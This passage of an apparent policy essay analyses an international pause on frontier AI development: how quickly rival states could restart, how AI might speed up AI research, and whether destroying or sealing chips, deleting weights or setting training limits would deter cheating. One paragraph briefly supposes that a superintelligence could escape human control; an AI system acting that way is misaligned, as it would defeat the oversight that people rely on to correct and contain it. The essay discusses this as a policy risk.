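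These are a company's figures about its own product, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. If writing code were a third of the work of building a better model, and AI made that third eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.4 times faster. Much of the rest is deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research, and that public evidence doesn't settle it.

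Ho and colleagues found that frontier models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It isn't possible to tell from benchmark scores alone whether AI's help with research contributed to the change. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) introduces simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR, which assesses risks from frontier AI, wanted these models because it doesn't know whether to expect an acceleration.

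A lead would also be worth less if the rival could copy the model. A state racing in secret would not offer it to the public, so nobody could train a cheaper model on its answers. Spies might still steal the weights, and Scher doubts that companies could keep them from a well-resourced government. Such a theft may quickly erase the state's entire lead, whereas a state that loses one warhead to a spy still has the rest of its arsenal.

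The current evidence therefore supports a modest speed-up more strongly than an explosive one. But it comes from weaker models than a race to resume would produce, and governments in a crisis would be guessing about the stronger ones.

### Would a slower restart be safer?

Governments could try to make a restart take longer by destroying more of what remains. Destroying declared chips is easy to verify because inspectors can watch them being shredded. Replacing them would take years if the treaty also controlled chip factories.

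Destroying chips makes a sudden race less likely but successful cheating much more rewarding. Suppose both sides destroyed nine-tenths of their declared chips. A training run that took 90 days would then take 900, so an open race would be very slow. But a million undeclared chips, now about 5 per cent of the world's total, would be about a third of the chips that remained. If A finished a hidden project unnoticed, B would need 910 days to catch up instead of 100.

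Deleting weights is worse, because nobody can verify it. If a rival keeps a copy of its model and an honest state needs another 90 days to recreate the one it deleted, the rival's lead after expelling the inspectors grows from 2 days to 92. Anyone can also keep the open-weight models already in circulation.

Sealing the chips would be safer than destroying them. Koopmanschap and Barten would let inspectors switch off hardware they can't monitor and keep checking that it stays off. If unsealing took both sides an extra 50 days, the lead from an open breakout would still be two days, but the warning would grow from 98 days to 148. Sealing would also mean losing whatever useful work those chips were doing.

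A looser limit would not lengthen the restart, since companies would keep their teams in practice and their largest data centres in use, but it would make cheating easier to catch. Of the four proposals with training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's is the strictest, and two allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to exceed that, and even 100,000 would need about 230 days. But companies could legally train models with a thousand times more computation than MIRI would permit, and nobody knows whether such models would already be dangerous.

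### Could readiness to resume deter cheating?

Sagan's latent deterrence would arise almost automatically under an AI halt, because each side can see that the other's data centres are running. A government thinking of expelling the inspectors would expect its rival to do the same within days. That threat deters hidden work less, because a government that expects to cheat unnoticed doesn't expect a response.

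The threat to resume AI development also has a weakness that the threat to rearm lacks. Rebuilding its bombs gives a state some protection against a rival's bombs, but building a second superintelligence gives it no protection if the first escapes human control, and the second may escape too. So the more a government fears losing control of AI, the less believable its threat becomes. A government that mainly fears its rival would make the threat more convincingly, but would also be more tempted to leave the treaty.

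Governments would therefore need other responses. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular site, then demanding closer monitoring there, and finally requiring a temporary shutdown of the chips involved or imposing partial penalties. Each step lets a worried government respond without resuming, an option Schelling's disarmed states lacked when they had only days. With equal numbers of chips and three months' warning, governments would have time to try these steps, and a race in every crisis seems unlikely. Schelling's fear is much better founded if one side can restart far faster than the other, or if a two-month lead really would be worth almost two years of research.
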